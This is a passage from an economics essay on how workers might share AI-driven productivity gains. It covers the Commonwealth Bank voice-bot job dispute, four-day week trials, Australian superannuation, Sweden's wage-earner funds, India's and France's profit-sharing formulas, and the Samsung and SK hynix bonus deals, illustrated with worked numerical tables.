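In the best-known AI dispute so far, the Commonwealth Bank announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, arguing that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope. In August the bank apologised, admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the roles, and let the workers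 keep their jobs, so the Commission did not have to rule.

The union had a strong case because the bot had not replaced the work. If it had, the bank could have consulted everyone properly and still made the cuts. Existing law therefore works best against employers that overestimate AI, and offers much less to workers whom AI can replace. Greg Jericho, chief economist at the Australia Institute, named Qantas and National Australia Bank among the companies whose workers were losing jobs to technology. In *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time*, Jericho (2026) argues that the huge investment in AI can pay off only if AI replaces labour.

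Unions want to be involved earlier. In 2025 the ACTU called for agreements that would require employers to consult staff before introducing AI and to guarantee job security. *For All of Us* (Dyrenfurth, Whitworth and Meagher 2026), a report by a Labor-aligned research centre, proposes compulsory consultation and human review wherever AI systems materially affect working conditions, along with an expert panel on AI in the Fair Work Commission. In the foreword, the head of the shop workers' union asks for a say before and during deployment. Such a say would go further than the 1984 clause if it let workers contest the decision to introduce AI.

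### The four-day week

In August 2025, before a government meeting on economic reform, the ACTU called for a four-day week without loss of pay, so that workers would share in the gains from AI and other technology. It suggested extra rostered days off or more annual leave for industries where a four-day week would not be suitable. The ACTU made this call as a policy proposal and did not bring it to the Commission as a test case like those of 1927 and 1947.

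Some business leaders also predict shorter hours. Jericho quotes Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, who said in 2026 that AI could let some people support a family on three days' work a week. Jericho does not believe companies will offer this. Beeby similarly wrote in 1927 that employers had rarely conceded better conditions voluntarily.

Some employers have voluntarily tried a four-day week, usually keeping full pay while cutting hours towards 80 per cent and asking staff to maintain output. In Britain, 61 organisations with about 2,900 workers took part in a six-month trial in 2022, and 56 continued afterwards. Among those that supplied suitable figures, revenue rose by an average of 1.4 per cent during the trial.

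The largest study of such trials appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, including Australia and New Zealand, before and after six months of reduced hours. The organisations first spent about eight weeks reorganising work, for example by dropping unnecessary meetings. Employees reported less burnout, better mental and physical health and greater job satisfaction. A comparison group of 285 employees at 12 organisations that kept their normal hours showed no such improvements.

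These results are good evidence that people are happier with a shorter week, but weaker evidence about its cost. The organisations volunteered rather than being assigned at random, so they were probably the ones that expected it to work. Employees reported their own well-being, and they had a reason to want the trial to succeed. A tribunal would have to impose the same hours on hospitals and factories, where cutting meetings saves little and somebody has to cover the fifth day.

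### Hours and severance in the worked economy

In the lagging-pay case, all 100 workers still earn 60 and each now produces 200. Suppose a tribunal cuts their hours, keeps their pay at 60, and output falls in proportion to hours.

| | Full week | Four-day week | Half week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 20,000 | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Total wages | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Income of owners | 14,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
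| Labour's share | 30% | 37.5% | 60% |

The half week restores labour's share by giving up all the extra output. Workers can buy what they could before AI while working half the hours, and owners gain nothing. Dethridge anticipated this in 1927, remarking that workers who thought profits excessive might choose to work less and so shrink the surplus. A less drastic settlement would combine a four-day week with pay of 96, which would also bring labour's share to 60 per cent and leave the owners with 6,400.

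If workers on a four-day week produced as much as before, as the trials intended, output would stay at 20,000 and labour's share at 30 per cent. The workers would gain a day off at no cost to the owners. Labour's share cannot measure how much employees benefit from shorter hours, because it leaves out the value of their free time.

Speed is another problem. Australia took about 60 years to reduce the standard week from 48 hours to 38, a cut of 21 per cent. Halving the working week after a sudden doubling of output would require a much larger cut in far less time.

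In the lost-jobs case, 50 people work full-time for 120. They could share their jobs with the other 50, so that 100 people each work half the hours.

| | 50 on full hours | 100 on half hours, same hourly pay | 100 on half hours, same weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of each worker | 120 | 60 | 120 |
| Total wages | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Income of owners | 14,000 | 14,000 | 8,000 |
| Labour's share | 30% | 30% | 60% |
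| Cost of one full-time job | 120 | 120 | 240 |

If shorter hours spread the work at the same hourly pay, everybody earns 60 again. The total wage bill doesn't change, so the owners lose nothing. The 50 people who had kept their jobs lose half their income, and they would probably resist.

The last column follows the approach of 1927 and 1947, when weekly pay did not fall with hours. Employers pay the same hourly rate as under the prices-plus-productivity rule, but the wages that rule gave to the 50 people in work, 240 each, are now shared among all 100. This depends on employers hiring the other 50. A tribunal could limit the hours in a job, but its awards did not oblige firms to hire people to cover the lost hours. With labour twice as expensive, firms might buy more AI instead.

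The Court doubted that shorter hours created jobs. In 1935 Dethridge wrote that as a remedy for unemployment they would "almost certainly be valueless", and in 1947 the judges called spreading employment in a depression an idea "already exploded". Both comments were about slumps, which are temporary. When jobs are lost permanently, the case for sharing the remaining work is stronger, provided that the unemployed can do the same jobs.

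Severance pay raises labour's share only briefly. If each of the 50 dismissed workers had nine years' service and earned 60 a year, each would get 16 weeks' pay, or about 18.50. The total would be 923, roughly 9 per cent of the 10,000 that owners gain from AI in the first year. Owners pay nothing in later years, and the dismissed workers have no wage. The payment would also do little to slow job cuts, since an employer recovers it from the saved wage in 16 weeks, before counting the cost of the AI.

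The result also depends on the size of the employer. If the 100 workers had been spread evenly among ten firms, each firm would have had fewer than 15 employees, and the law would ordinarily entitle none of the workers to severance pay.

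## Productivity gains paid as retirement savings

In September 1985 Australia's unions agreed to accept part of a productivity gain as savings that workers could not spend until they retired. They had been preparing to claim a 4 per cent pay rise because output per worker had risen. Under a new version of the Accord, they would instead ask employers to pay 3 per cent of wages into retirement funds. Contributions to an invested fund slowly make workers part-owners of capital, which higher pay and shorter hours do not.

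### Why savings and not cash

Until then, retirement funds had mainly served better-paid men. The Australian Treasury's *Towards higher retirement incomes for Australians* records that in 1974 they covered 41 per cent of male employees and less than 17 per cent of female employees. By 1984 they covered 81 per cent of workers in mining but only 36 per cent in the private sector as a whole. Private employers contributed an average of 3.5 cents per dollar of wages in 1986-87, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Award rates, earnings, income and labour costs*. Only about a third of their workers belonged to a fund, so the contributions may have been worth up to a tenth of those members' pay.

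The storemen and packers' union set up its own superannuation fund in 1978. Members kept their savings when they changed employers, and the union used industrial action to make firms contribute. *The rise and rise of occupational superannuation under Labor* presents the fund as a challenge to the older idea that superannuation was an employer's reward for long service.

The government supported retirement contributions over a cash wage increase mainly for broader economic reasons. The Australian dollar had fallen by about 20 per cent, foreign debt was growing, and inflation was picking up again. Workers would have spent most of a cash increase, some of it on imports. A retirement contribution still benefited workers, but it added to national saving, and the government expected it to reduce the cost of age pensions later. Employers would also avoid the payroll tax and accident insurance premiums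 that came with higher wages.

Under the wage rules of the time, the unions could win savings more easily than cash. The claim would also extend superannuation to women and manual workers, whom existing schemes covered least. Plowman (1991), in *Australian wages policy 1983-90*, adds a political reason for the deal, which came in the week that the unions held their congress and John Howard, who wanted to deregulate the labour market, became leader of the opposition. As part of the deal, the unions accepted for the first time that the next wage adjustment would fall up to 2 per cent short of inflation, in return for tax cuts.

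### The decisions of 1986 and 1987

Little of the original claim survived in the Australian Conciliation and Arbitration Commission's *National Wage Case June 1986* (1986). The unions put productivity growth at 2.2 per cent a year and said that 4.4 per cent was available after two years. The Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, put it at 1.4 per cent. It used total factor productivity, which compares output with both labour and capital and so excludes growth in output per worker that comes from giving each worker more equipment. The unions calculated that if wages had followed this measure from 1966-67 to 1984-85, labour's share of GDP would have fallen from 61 to 51 per cent.

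The Commission leaned towards the unions' measure and put productivity growth at 1.6 to 2 per cent a year, but refused to distribute any past growth. It said those gains had already gone into higher profits and lower inflation, and that only future productivity growth could pay for new labour costs. With export prices falling, it was not confident that there would be much, and it rejected the 4 per cent in cash.

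It also refused to impose superannuation on employers, who professed "absolute antipathy" to the claim and had many practical objections, such as who would choose the fund. However, the High Court had confirmed in May that the Commission had the power to deal with superannuation, and many unions and employers were already making agreements. The Commission worried that these would escape its control, as over-award pay had. It therefore offered to approve them on certain conditions:

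- contributions could not exceed 3 per cent of ordinary-time earnings;
- they could not be backdated, or normally begin before January 1987;
- the employer's consent had to be genuine.

The main employers' confederation warned that 3 per cent would not provide an adequate retirement income and would lead to claims for more. The unions agreed that it was inadequate and said they would argue later claims on their merits. The rate is now 12 per cent.

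Employers could still block superannuation by withholding consent, so in March 1987 the Commission decided to arbitrate if negotiation and conciliation failed, still with a limit of 3 per cent (Tasmanian Industrial Commission, 1989). Disputes then shifted to the choice of fund. In Tasmania, health unions wanted private hospitals to pay into HESTA, a national industry fund that accepted casual workers and let members keep their savings when they moved. Hospital employers preferred their own schemes, while most aged care employers wanted a state-based fund.

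Tribunals more than doubled superannuation coverage in Australia's private sector in four years. *Superannuation in Australia*, a timeline by APRA, the national regulator of pension funds, puts coverage at 32 per cent in 1987 and 68 per cent in 1991.

### From awards to a statute

In 1991 the Commission refused a second 3 per cent, although the government supported the claim. Many employers were not paying what they already owed, and unions could enforce an award only by bringing a case. The Commission wanted a national conference to address these problems. The government decided to legislate instead, and the Superannuation Guarantee took effect in July 1992.

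The Guarantee works through a tax. Under the original rules, an employer that contributed too little owed the tax office the shortfall, plus interest and an administrative fee, and could not deduct this charge from its taxable profit. In 1908 the High Court struck down Deakin's attempt to raise wages through a tax, but in 2011 it upheld the superannuation charge.

The compulsory rate began at 3 per cent, or 4 per cent for larger employers, and reached 9 per cent by 2002, according to the investment platform Pearler. Governments then delayed further increases, and the rate was only 9.5 per cent in 2020. It rose by half a point each July from 2021 until it reached 12 per cent in 2025. Parliament set these steps in advance, so contributions no longer depended on evidence about productivity.

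### Who owns the savings

Superannuation funds held about $41 billion in 1987. By June 2026 they held $4,767 billion, up 9.5 per cent in a year, according to APRA (2026). This is more than one and a half times Australia's annual GDP. The larger funds keep over half of their money in shares, with more invested in foreign companies than in Australian ones.

Share prices affect the pool of superannuation savings far more than they affect wages. The Australian Bureau of Statistics reported in *Superannuation drives 1.0% growth in household wealth* (2026) that superannuation assets grew by 5.2 per cent in the June quarter of 2026, mainly because share markets recovered from a fall in March. Members bear the investment risk themselves. In 1982-83, 82 per cent of fund members belonged to schemes that promised a defined benefit, but by 1999-2000, 86 per cent had accounts whose value depended on contributions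 and investment returns.

Cedar News' *Australians' superannuation to hit $5 trillion. How well is it serving us?* (2026) calculates that $5 trillion would come to $178,571 for every Australian. This average is a poor guide to a typical person's savings because the assets are unevenly spread. *Superannuation Statistics* (2026), from the funds' industry association, ASFA, shows that funds with fewer than seven members, mostly run by families for themselves, have under 5 per cent of accounts but 24 per cent of the assets. Their average account is about $880,000, compared with about $139,000 in the larger funds.

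Women retire with less than men. In the early 2020s, the median balance was a little over $200,000 for men aged 60 to 64 and about a quarter lower for women of the same age, according to Tax Office figures. Contributions are a percentage of pay, so years of part-time work or unpaid care reduce them, and the lost investment returns widen the gap further.

The tax rules also favour high earners. Most contributions are taxed at a flat 15 per cent, which saves a lot for someone who would otherwise pay 45 per cent but little or nothing for someone on a low wage. The government does refund the tax to the lowest-paid. Until 2022, employers did not have to contribute for anyone earning under $450 a month, and the self-employed are still outside the compulsory scheme.

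### How much workers paid for it

Employers make the contributions, but they may recover the cost by giving smaller pay rises. In 1986 this exchange was partly explicit. *Notes of a speech to the Institute of Management Consultants of Australia* (Easson, 1991) describes the 3 per cent contribution as a trade-off for "postponed" productivity gains. But workers might otherwise have received nothing, because the Commission had rejected the cash claim outright. They were also accepting pay rises below inflation, and Plowman puts the fall in real wages under the Accord at 10 to 11 per cent.

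The best evidence on the later increases comes from a 2020 study by the Grattan Institute, a think tank. Its researchers examined about 80,000 workplace agreements made between 1991 and 2018. They found that when the compulsory contribution rate went up, smaller pay rises offset on average about 80 per cent of employers' extra cost within two or three years. Economists at the Australian National University reached a similar conclusion from individual tax records.

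Jim Stanford, an economist at the Australia Institute, had argued the opposite in 2019. He found no sign in national figures that wages grew more slowly when contributions rose. Wage growth was also unusually weak after 2014, when the contribution rate was frozen and employers had, in theory, more to spend on pay. His findings are a reasonable warning against expecting an equal pay rise whenever parliament cancels a contribution increase. They are weaker evidence on whether higher contributions slow wage growth, because national wage growth also depends on factors such as the end of the mining boom.

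The Grattan study has limits too. It covers workers with collective agreements, whose employers knew years ahead that contributions would rise and could allow for it in their offers. The evidence for workers on the minimum wage is more direct. In 2013, when contributions rose from 9 to 9.25 per cent, the Fair Work Commission said it had raised the minimum wage by less than it otherwise would have.

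Workers have therefore probably paid for most of their superannuation themselves, but compulsory contributions moved their money into assets that earn a share of future profits.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden's policy of equal pay for equal work had raised profits at its most successful firms. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner proposed that larger firms issue new shares each year, worth 20 per cent of their profits, to funds controlled by unions. The union confederation adopted the plan in 1976.

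A firm would not have to pay out any cash, so it could still invest the money. Its existing shareholders would bear the cost, because each of their shares would represent a smaller part of the company. If a firm earned 10 per cent a year on its capital, the funds would gain about 2 per cent of the firm annually and would own half after roughly 35 years. Workers would own the shares collectively and could not sell them or withdraw a personal balance.

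Employers saw this as the gradual socialisation of Swedish industry, and in October 1983 about 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm. The Social Democrats were not enthusiastic either. While parliament debated the law that year, a photographer caught their finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, writing a rude verse about the funds.

The version that began in 1984 was much weaker. Five regional funds bought ordinary shares on the stock market with money from a tax on high profits and a small addition to the payroll tax. No fund could hold more than 8 per cent of the votes in a listed company, and each had to pay a 3 per cent real return to the state pension system. The taxes ended as planned in 1990, when the funds owned only a few per cent of the stock market. A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election and abolished the funds, and much of the money went to research foundations.

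Australia's funds became far larger than Sweden's, perhaps partly because the savings were in personal accounts. Abolishing them would have taken money from millions of voters, whereas Swedes had no personal accounts in their funds. However, personal accounts reproduce wage inequality in retirement savings. Australian funds also did not threaten company owners, because the funds have a legal duty to serve their members' financial interests. A fund can therefore profit when a company it invests in replaces some of the fund's own members with AI.

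### Savings in the worked economy

A 12 per cent contribution on total wages of 6,000 yields 720 a year. If AI doubles output but leaves total wages unchanged, the contribution still yields 720, but its share of output falls from 7.2 to 3.6 per cent. If smaller pay rises offset four-fifths of the cost, owners pay only about 144 of the 720.

Assets workers already own do much better. Suppose their funds hold a fifth of all capital, split equally among the 100 people who worked before AI.

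| | Before AI | Lagging-pay case | Lost-jobs case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contributions | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| For each person with a job | 7.20 | 7.20 | 14.40 |
| For each person without a job | – | – | 0 |
| Income of the funds | 800 | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| For each of the 100 people | 8 | 28 | 28 |

The 28 also goes to people without work, and equals nearly half of their old wage. None of the earlier mechanisms gives them a continuing income unless they find a job or have children. Labour's share still falls to 30 per cent, because statisticians count fund earnings as income from capital. Workers' total income, including fund earnings, falls from 68 to 44 per cent of output. To keep it at 68 per cent, the funds would have to own about 54 per cent of all capital.

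Retirement funds can also give workers a share of profits that a wage tribunal cannot reach, such as those of a foreign supplier that charges Australian firms 5,000 a year for AI. If the whole charge is profit and the funds own a fifth of the supplier, their members' share is 1,000 a year.

The same contributions buy workers a much smaller share of capital after AI raises its value. If investors value capital at ten times its annual income, AI raises the value of all capital from 40,000 to 140,000. Meidner's share issue keeps pace with this rise because it depends on profits.

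| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all capital | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| Contributions at 12% of wages | 720 | 720 |
| Part of all capital they buy each year | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| New shares at 20% of profits | 800 | 2,800 |
| Part of all capital they represent | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Contributions would take 39 years to buy a fifth of all capital after AI, compared with 11 years before it, not counting reinvested earnings. Young workers who start work after the change would therefore gain little from either their contributions or past savings.

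Equal accounts are also unrealistic. If the 50 people who lost their jobs were younger and lower-paid, and owned a quarter of the funds' assets, each would receive 14 a year and each person still in work would receive 42. Those without a job would generally have to wait for the money, because Australians cannot usually withdraw superannuation before the age of 60. People who had never had a paid job would have no account.

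## Formulas for sharing a firm's profits

Meidner's funds would have given workers a claim on profits through shares. A tribunal or a parliament can give them this claim more directly by ordering each firm to pay its workers part of the year's profit. Australia's Commission refused to base award pay on one firm's profits, though from 1987 it approved some pay rises in return for greater efficiency at particular workplaces. India's tribunals worked out a formula for sharing profits in 1950, and France has had a compulsory one since 1967. In South Korea, unions at two makers of AI memory chips recently won formulas by bargaining.

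### India's formula of 1950

India also had compulsory adjudication of labour disputes. In 1950 its Labour Appellate Tribunal settled a dispute between Bombay's cotton mill owners and their workers over the annual bonus. It reasoned that workers and capital both contribute to a firm's earnings, so workers should benefit "if there is a surplus after meeting prior or necessary charges", as quoted in the Supreme Court of India's *Indian Hume Pipe Company Limited v. Their Workmen*. Gajendragadkar (1959), in *The Associated Cement Companies vs Its Workmen & Another*, gives a second reason for a bonus, that it could fill part of the gap between actual wages and a living wage. Higgins, by contrast, had required employers to pay a living wage whatever their profits.

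Suppose that a mill makes a gross profit of 1,000 after paying wages. The formula subtracts the prior charges in order:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gross profit | 1,000 |
| Less normal depreciation | 200 |
| Less income tax, here 40% of the remaining 800 | 320 |
| Less a return on paid-up capital, 6% of 3,000 | 180 |
| Less a return on working capital, 2% of 1,000 | 20 |
| Less rehabilitation of plant | 180 |
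| Available surplus | 100 |

The workers, the firm and the shareholders then all had a claim on the 100. The firm could claim money for expansion, and the shareholders could ask for more than their 6 per cent. The formula did not fix how much each received, so the tribunal weighed factors such as the gap between actual and living wages and the dividends that similar firms paid.

"Rehabilitation", the replacement and modernisation of worn-out plant, caused most of the trouble. Depreciation covers only what a machine originally cost, and prices had risen steeply. The tribunal therefore multiplied the original cost by an estimate of how much prices would have risen by the time the machine needed replacing. If the mill's plant cost 2,000 and the multiplier is 1.8, replacing it will cost 3,600. If the tribunal subtracts 100 for scrap value and 1,700 for reserves the mill already holds, then spreads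 the remaining 1,800 over ten years, the annual charge is 180. With a multiplier of 2.3, the charge would be 280 and the surplus would be zero.

Workers at Associated Cement, India's largest cement maker, complained of this. They had received a bonus of three months' wages for 1953-54 and wanted six or seven. The company replied that a strict calculation left no surplus. In 1959 the Supreme Court accepted that the formula might need revising, but said this was a job for a high-powered commission. In another case, the Supreme Court of India records that a tribunal found no surplus at some West Bengal mills in any of the four years from 1955-56 to 1958-59, and awarded nothing.

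The judges did limit what employers could subtract. The Supreme Court of India had already ruled out deducting the extra depreciation that tax law allowed, because counting a tax concession as a cost would be unfair to workers. Tribunals could also strike out entries a firm had made in bad faith to reduce its profit, though Gajendragadkar warned them against "dissecting the balance-sheet too minutely".

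### The Payment of Bonus Act

The government appointed a commission in 1961, and parliament passed the Payment of Bonus Act in 1965. The Act applied to factories and to other establishments with at least 20 employees. It dropped the rehabilitation charge and instead gave shareholders a higher return of 8.5 per cent on paid-up equity and 6 per cent on reserves. It also fixed the workers' share of the surplus at 60 per cent for most companies.

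If the mill's reserves are 1,000, its surplus under the Act is 480 − 255 − 60 = 165. Workers get a bonus of 99, which is 11 per cent of a wage bill of 900.

The Act also set a minimum bonus, at first 4 per cent of annual wages, which parliament raised in the 1970s to 8.33 per cent, or one month's pay. Firms owe this minimum even if they have no surplus. The maximum bonus is 20 per cent of annual wages. If the mill's gross profit doubled to 2,000 and nothing else changed, the workers' part of the surplus would be 459, but the maximum would limit their bonus to 180. The mill would carry forward up to another 180 to top up bonuses in bad years, and keep the rest.

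The floor made part of the bonus a deferred wage, which workers received whether or not the firm did well, and the ceiling stopped them from sharing fully in a boom.

The Code on Wages, passed in 2019, replaced the Act when it took effect in November 2025. It keeps the floor of 8.33 per cent and the ceiling of 20 per cent, and raises the workers' share of the surplus to 67 per cent except at banks. It leaves governments to set the earnings limit above which employees have no right to a bonus, which was 21,000 rupees a month under the old Act.

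### France's formula

French profit-sharing, known as *participation*, dates from an ordinance of August 1967, as the deputy Candelier, in *Question écrite n° 125*, reminded the government. It is compulsory for firms that have had at least 50 employees for five years, according to the French Ministry of the Economy (2023). The French Ministry of Labour (2024) gives the legal minimum as

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\,(B - 0.05\,C)\times\frac{S}{V}$$

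Here $R$ is the amount the firm must set aside for its workers, $B$ is its taxable profit after tax, $C$ is its equity (the shareholders' money in the business), $S$ is its wage bill and $V$ is its value added. Shareholders therefore keep the first 5 per cent return on their equity, much as in India. Workers are owed nothing if profit is below that, according to *L'épargne salariale dans l'entreprise*, a guide from the training firm GERESO.

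Value added is roughly wages plus taxes, interest, depreciation and profit, according to the tax authority's official guidance, BOFiP's *Les salaires et la valeur ajoutée*. $S/V$ is therefore close to labour's share of income within the firm. Multiplying by it gives workers a share of the profit in proportion to their part in production, so they get less of the profit as machines do more of the work.

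Suppose that the whole worked economy is one French firm with equity of 40,000, so that the first 2,000 of profit is exempt. Ignoring tax, the formula gives:

| | Before AI | After AI | If wages then fall to 2,000 | If wages fall to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Profit | 4,000 | 14,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Half of profit above 2,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
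| Wages over value added | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Payout | 600 | 1,800 | 800 | 0 |
| Payout as a share of profit | 15% | 13% | 4% | 0% |

If labour's share (wages divided by value added) had stayed at 60 per cent, the payout after AI would be 3,600, so the fall in labour's share halves the payout. With output at 20,000, the payout is highest when labour's share is 45 per cent. Below that, each further fall in labour's share raises profit but reduces the payout to workers.

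French law already lets a firm and its employees avoid this problem by agreeing on another formula, if it is at least as generous as the compulsory one. French Business Law's *Article L3324-2* mentions a third of taxable profit as a possible base. A third of 14,000 would be 4,667, and this amount would keep rising as labour's share fell. But an employer has no reason to agree to this without pressure, and the compulsory formula applies if there is no agreement.

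### The chipmakers' bonuses in South Korea

SK hynix makes memory chips, which AI data centres buy in huge quantities. Until 2021 it based bonuses on economic value added, a measure of profit after the cost of capital. After a dispute with staff that year, it switched to 10 per cent of operating profit, Kim reports in *SK Hynix "Pay Performance Bonuses Using 10% of Operating Profit"*. Operating profit is what remains after wages, materials and depreciation but before interest and tax, so the workers' share now came out before any return to shareholders. However, no one's bonus could exceed half of their annual salary.

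In September 2025 the company agreed to abolish that cap and raise wages by 6 per cent, according to Asia Economy's *SK Hynix Labor and Management Reach Tentative Agreement on 6% Wage Increase*. The company would pay 80 per cent of each bonus at once and the rest over the next two years, and keep the formula for ten years. Union delegates approved the deal with 95.4 per cent of the vote.

Workers at Samsung Electronics, the larger rival, saw those payouts and joined their union, whose membership grew from about 6,300 in September 2025 to over 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union wanted an uncapped, fixed share of operating profit. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal* puts its opening demand at 15 per cent, while Lim (2026), in *Samsung's profit-sharing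 strike could have been illegal under new guidance*, puts it at 20. Management offered 10 per cent with the existing cap. In March, 93.1 per cent of those voting authorised a strike, and the unions set it for 21 May to 7 June. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that the strike could cost Samsung up to 100 trillion won, or about $66 billion.

Three rounds of official mediation failed. On the afternoon before the strike, the labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, took over the talks in person, and the two sides settled about 90 minutes before the deadline. Unlike an Australian judge, he could not impose terms. The agreement had these main parts:

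- Samsung keeps its ordinary bonus, which is still capped at 50 per cent of salary, as Financial News (2026) reported.
- Chip workers also receive a new bonus, without a cap, from a pool of 10.5 per cent of the chip division's operating profit.
- Samsung pays the new bonus in its own shares, and only if the division earns more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028 and 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035, according to The Online Citizen's *Samsung chip workers ratify wage deal with bonus worth up to US$400,000* (2026).
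- From 2027, 60 per cent of the pool goes to the chip units that make a profit and 40 per cent to the whole chip division.

Quartz (2026) reported that 73.7 per cent of the 62,616 members who voted accepted the deal on 27 May. DW put the bonus at roughly $370,000 for each of about 78,000 workers.

By then SK hynix wanted to change its own agreement. It expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won for 2026, which meant about 700 million won (around $500,000) for each employee, and it proposed paying 60 per cent of that in shares. Production workers voted this down in August by 25 votes out of some 15,000 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*). In September 57 per cent accepted a version paid half in cash and half in shares, which the company said would last until 2034. The company would also make up any loss if the shares had fallen by the first day workers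 could sell them (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "60여 차례 설명회 끝 타결…함께 머리 맞대고 헤쳐 나갈 것"*).

### The dispute spreads

Other unions soon made similar demands, much as Australian unions had once copied the metalworkers. The Straits Times' *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reported that Hyundai Motor's workers struck for up to 30 per cent of the company's profit. Staff at Kakao, a messaging company, struck for up to 15 per cent of operating profit. Whereas a tribunal had decided whether an increase should spread in Australia, the outcome in South Korea depended on how much a strike would cost each employer.

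On 3 September the labour ministry then tried to close off this route with guidelines that let unions ask for a fixed percentage of profit but do not require employers to bargain over it. The ministry said such demands restrict business decisions and harm shareholders (The Korea Times, *Labor ministry's new guidelines exclude profit-linked bonus demands from mandatory bargaining*, 2026). Kim Young-hoon, who had brokered the Samsung deal in May, said the planned strike would have been illegal under these guidelines.

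Lim (2026) reports in *Korea limits scope for strikes over bonuses, AI and factory moves* that the guidelines do not bind the courts and that they exclude the decision to introduce AI from compulsory bargaining. They do not change existing agreements, so the chipmakers' workers keep their formulas, while other workers will find it harder to win one. 박 (2026) reports in *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만…노동계·경제계 모두 "불만"* that a national union federation said guidelines could not limit a constitutional right.

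Where no union or law requires a formula, the employer decides how to share the gains. At a conference in October 2026, Amanda Poole, head of personnel at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, asked how much of a 20 per cent productivity gain from AI the company should keep and how much it should give back to staff. "We haven't solved it," she said (Burleigh 2026, *The AI productivity boom has bosses asking what's in it for employees*).

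### Objections and replies

Profit depends on accounting choices. In India the argument was over the cost of new machinery. *Saisine pour avis de la Cour de cassation* (Contamine, 2015) describes a dispute at a French textile firm in which a court asked the country's highest civil court in 2015 how to define the profit term. Operating profit leaves less to argue about than economic value added because its formula is simpler, but it still depends on how quickly a firm writes off its equipment. If a firm buys AI servers for 10,000 and writes them off over five years, it reports a cost of 2,000 a year. If it writes them off over two and a half, it reports 4,000 a year, and a 10 per cent bonus pool shrinks by 200 a year during that period. In France, nobody can contest a profit figure in a bonus dispute once a tax inspector or auditor has certified it. This prevents prolonged litigation, but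 workers have to trust the certificate.

Firms can also move profit to where a sharing formula doesn't count it. The French formula counts only profit made in France, as French Business Law's *Article L3324-1* specifies. A French company that pays a foreign parent to use an AI system has less profit to share, however much its workers' output has grown.

Shareholders object that the money is theirs. Nam (2026), in *Profit-linked bonuses at Samsung, SK unlikely to spread across Korean biz*, reports that South Korea's industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, argued that a company belongs to its shareholders, who bear the risks, and said the government was considering requiring their approval. A shareholder group filed criminal complaints against the chief executives of both chipmakers. Bumki Son, an economist at Barclays, called the bonuses a "free option" because labour law protects workers from dismissal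 in bad years and the bonuses pay them in good ones.

This criticism applies partly to the SK hynix deal. Its workers agreed that the company could defer up to 3 per cent of wages in a loss-making year, which is very little compared with a bonus of several hundred thousand dollars. The criticism applies less to the Indian and French formulas, which pay shareholders a return first. Samsung's profit thresholds have a similar effect. The unions reply that bargaining over the fruits of work is one of their basic functions. India's Supreme Court took a similar view in 1959, describing ordinary profits as generally the joint result of capital and labour, in a judgment available on the legal database Indian Kanoon. The same judgment excluded windfalls that had nothing to do with workers' efforts. An employer might argue that profits from AI are such windfalls, although the judges did not require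 workers to show that they had contributed to each item of profit.

The unequal results are harder to defend. Samsung's first-quarter operating profit rose about 750 per cent in a year because of demand for AI chips, without a matching rise in its workers' productivity. South China Morning Post's *US$402,000 bonus splits Samsung device and chip workers as anger, feud mount* (2026) reports that workers who make its phones and televisions received about a hundredth of the chip workers' bonus. They protested, and the union that had signed the deal reportedly lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority of staff. In early December a second union refused to ratify the chip bonus and prepared to go to court, according to 박 (2026), *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효"*. Samsung's 60/40 split shares some of the windfall among chip units, and a firm could pool bonuses across all its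 divisions, but no firm-level formula can share the windfall with workers at other companies.

Profit-sharing has an advantage over a wage rise because it does not make hiring more expensive. If a firm must pay out a tenth of its profit, another worker still costs only the ordinary wage, and the owners keep nine-tenths of whatever that worker adds to profit. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *The Share Economy* (1984) that firms paying this way would therefore want to hire more people. For the same reason, a profit bonus gives a firm no extra incentive to replace workers with AI. But it can discourage investment, because workers also take a tenth of the return on new equipment. Exempting a normal return on capital from the shared profit, as India and France do, reduces that problem.

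### Profit-sharing in the worked economy

The table compares the three formulas, again treating the economy as one firm with equity of 40,000 and ignoring tax. The Indian figures use the 8.5 per cent return, the floor and the ceiling.

| | Total before AI | Total after AI | Each worker, lagging-pay case | Each worker, lost-jobs case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian statute | 500 | 1,200 | 12 | 24 |
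| French formula | 600 | 1,800 | 18 | 36 |
| A tenth of profit | 400 | 1,400 | 14 | 28 |

Under the Indian statute, workers' bonuses rise with profits from a floor of 8.33 per cent of wages to a ceiling of 20 per cent. Beyond that point, higher profits bring workers nothing more, because the ceiling depends on wages. A bonus set at a tenth of profit has no such limit, which is why removing the cap mattered so much at SK hynix.

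None of the three formulas comes close to restoring labour's share. A bonus of a tenth of profit, counted as pay, brings that share to 37 per cent after AI, compared with 64 per cent before. Raising it to 60 per cent would take a bonus of 43 per cent of all profit.

In the lost-jobs case, the 50 people who lose their jobs get nothing, and their dismissal doubles the bonus of each person who stays. A union of the remaining workers would therefore gain from keeping the payroll small.

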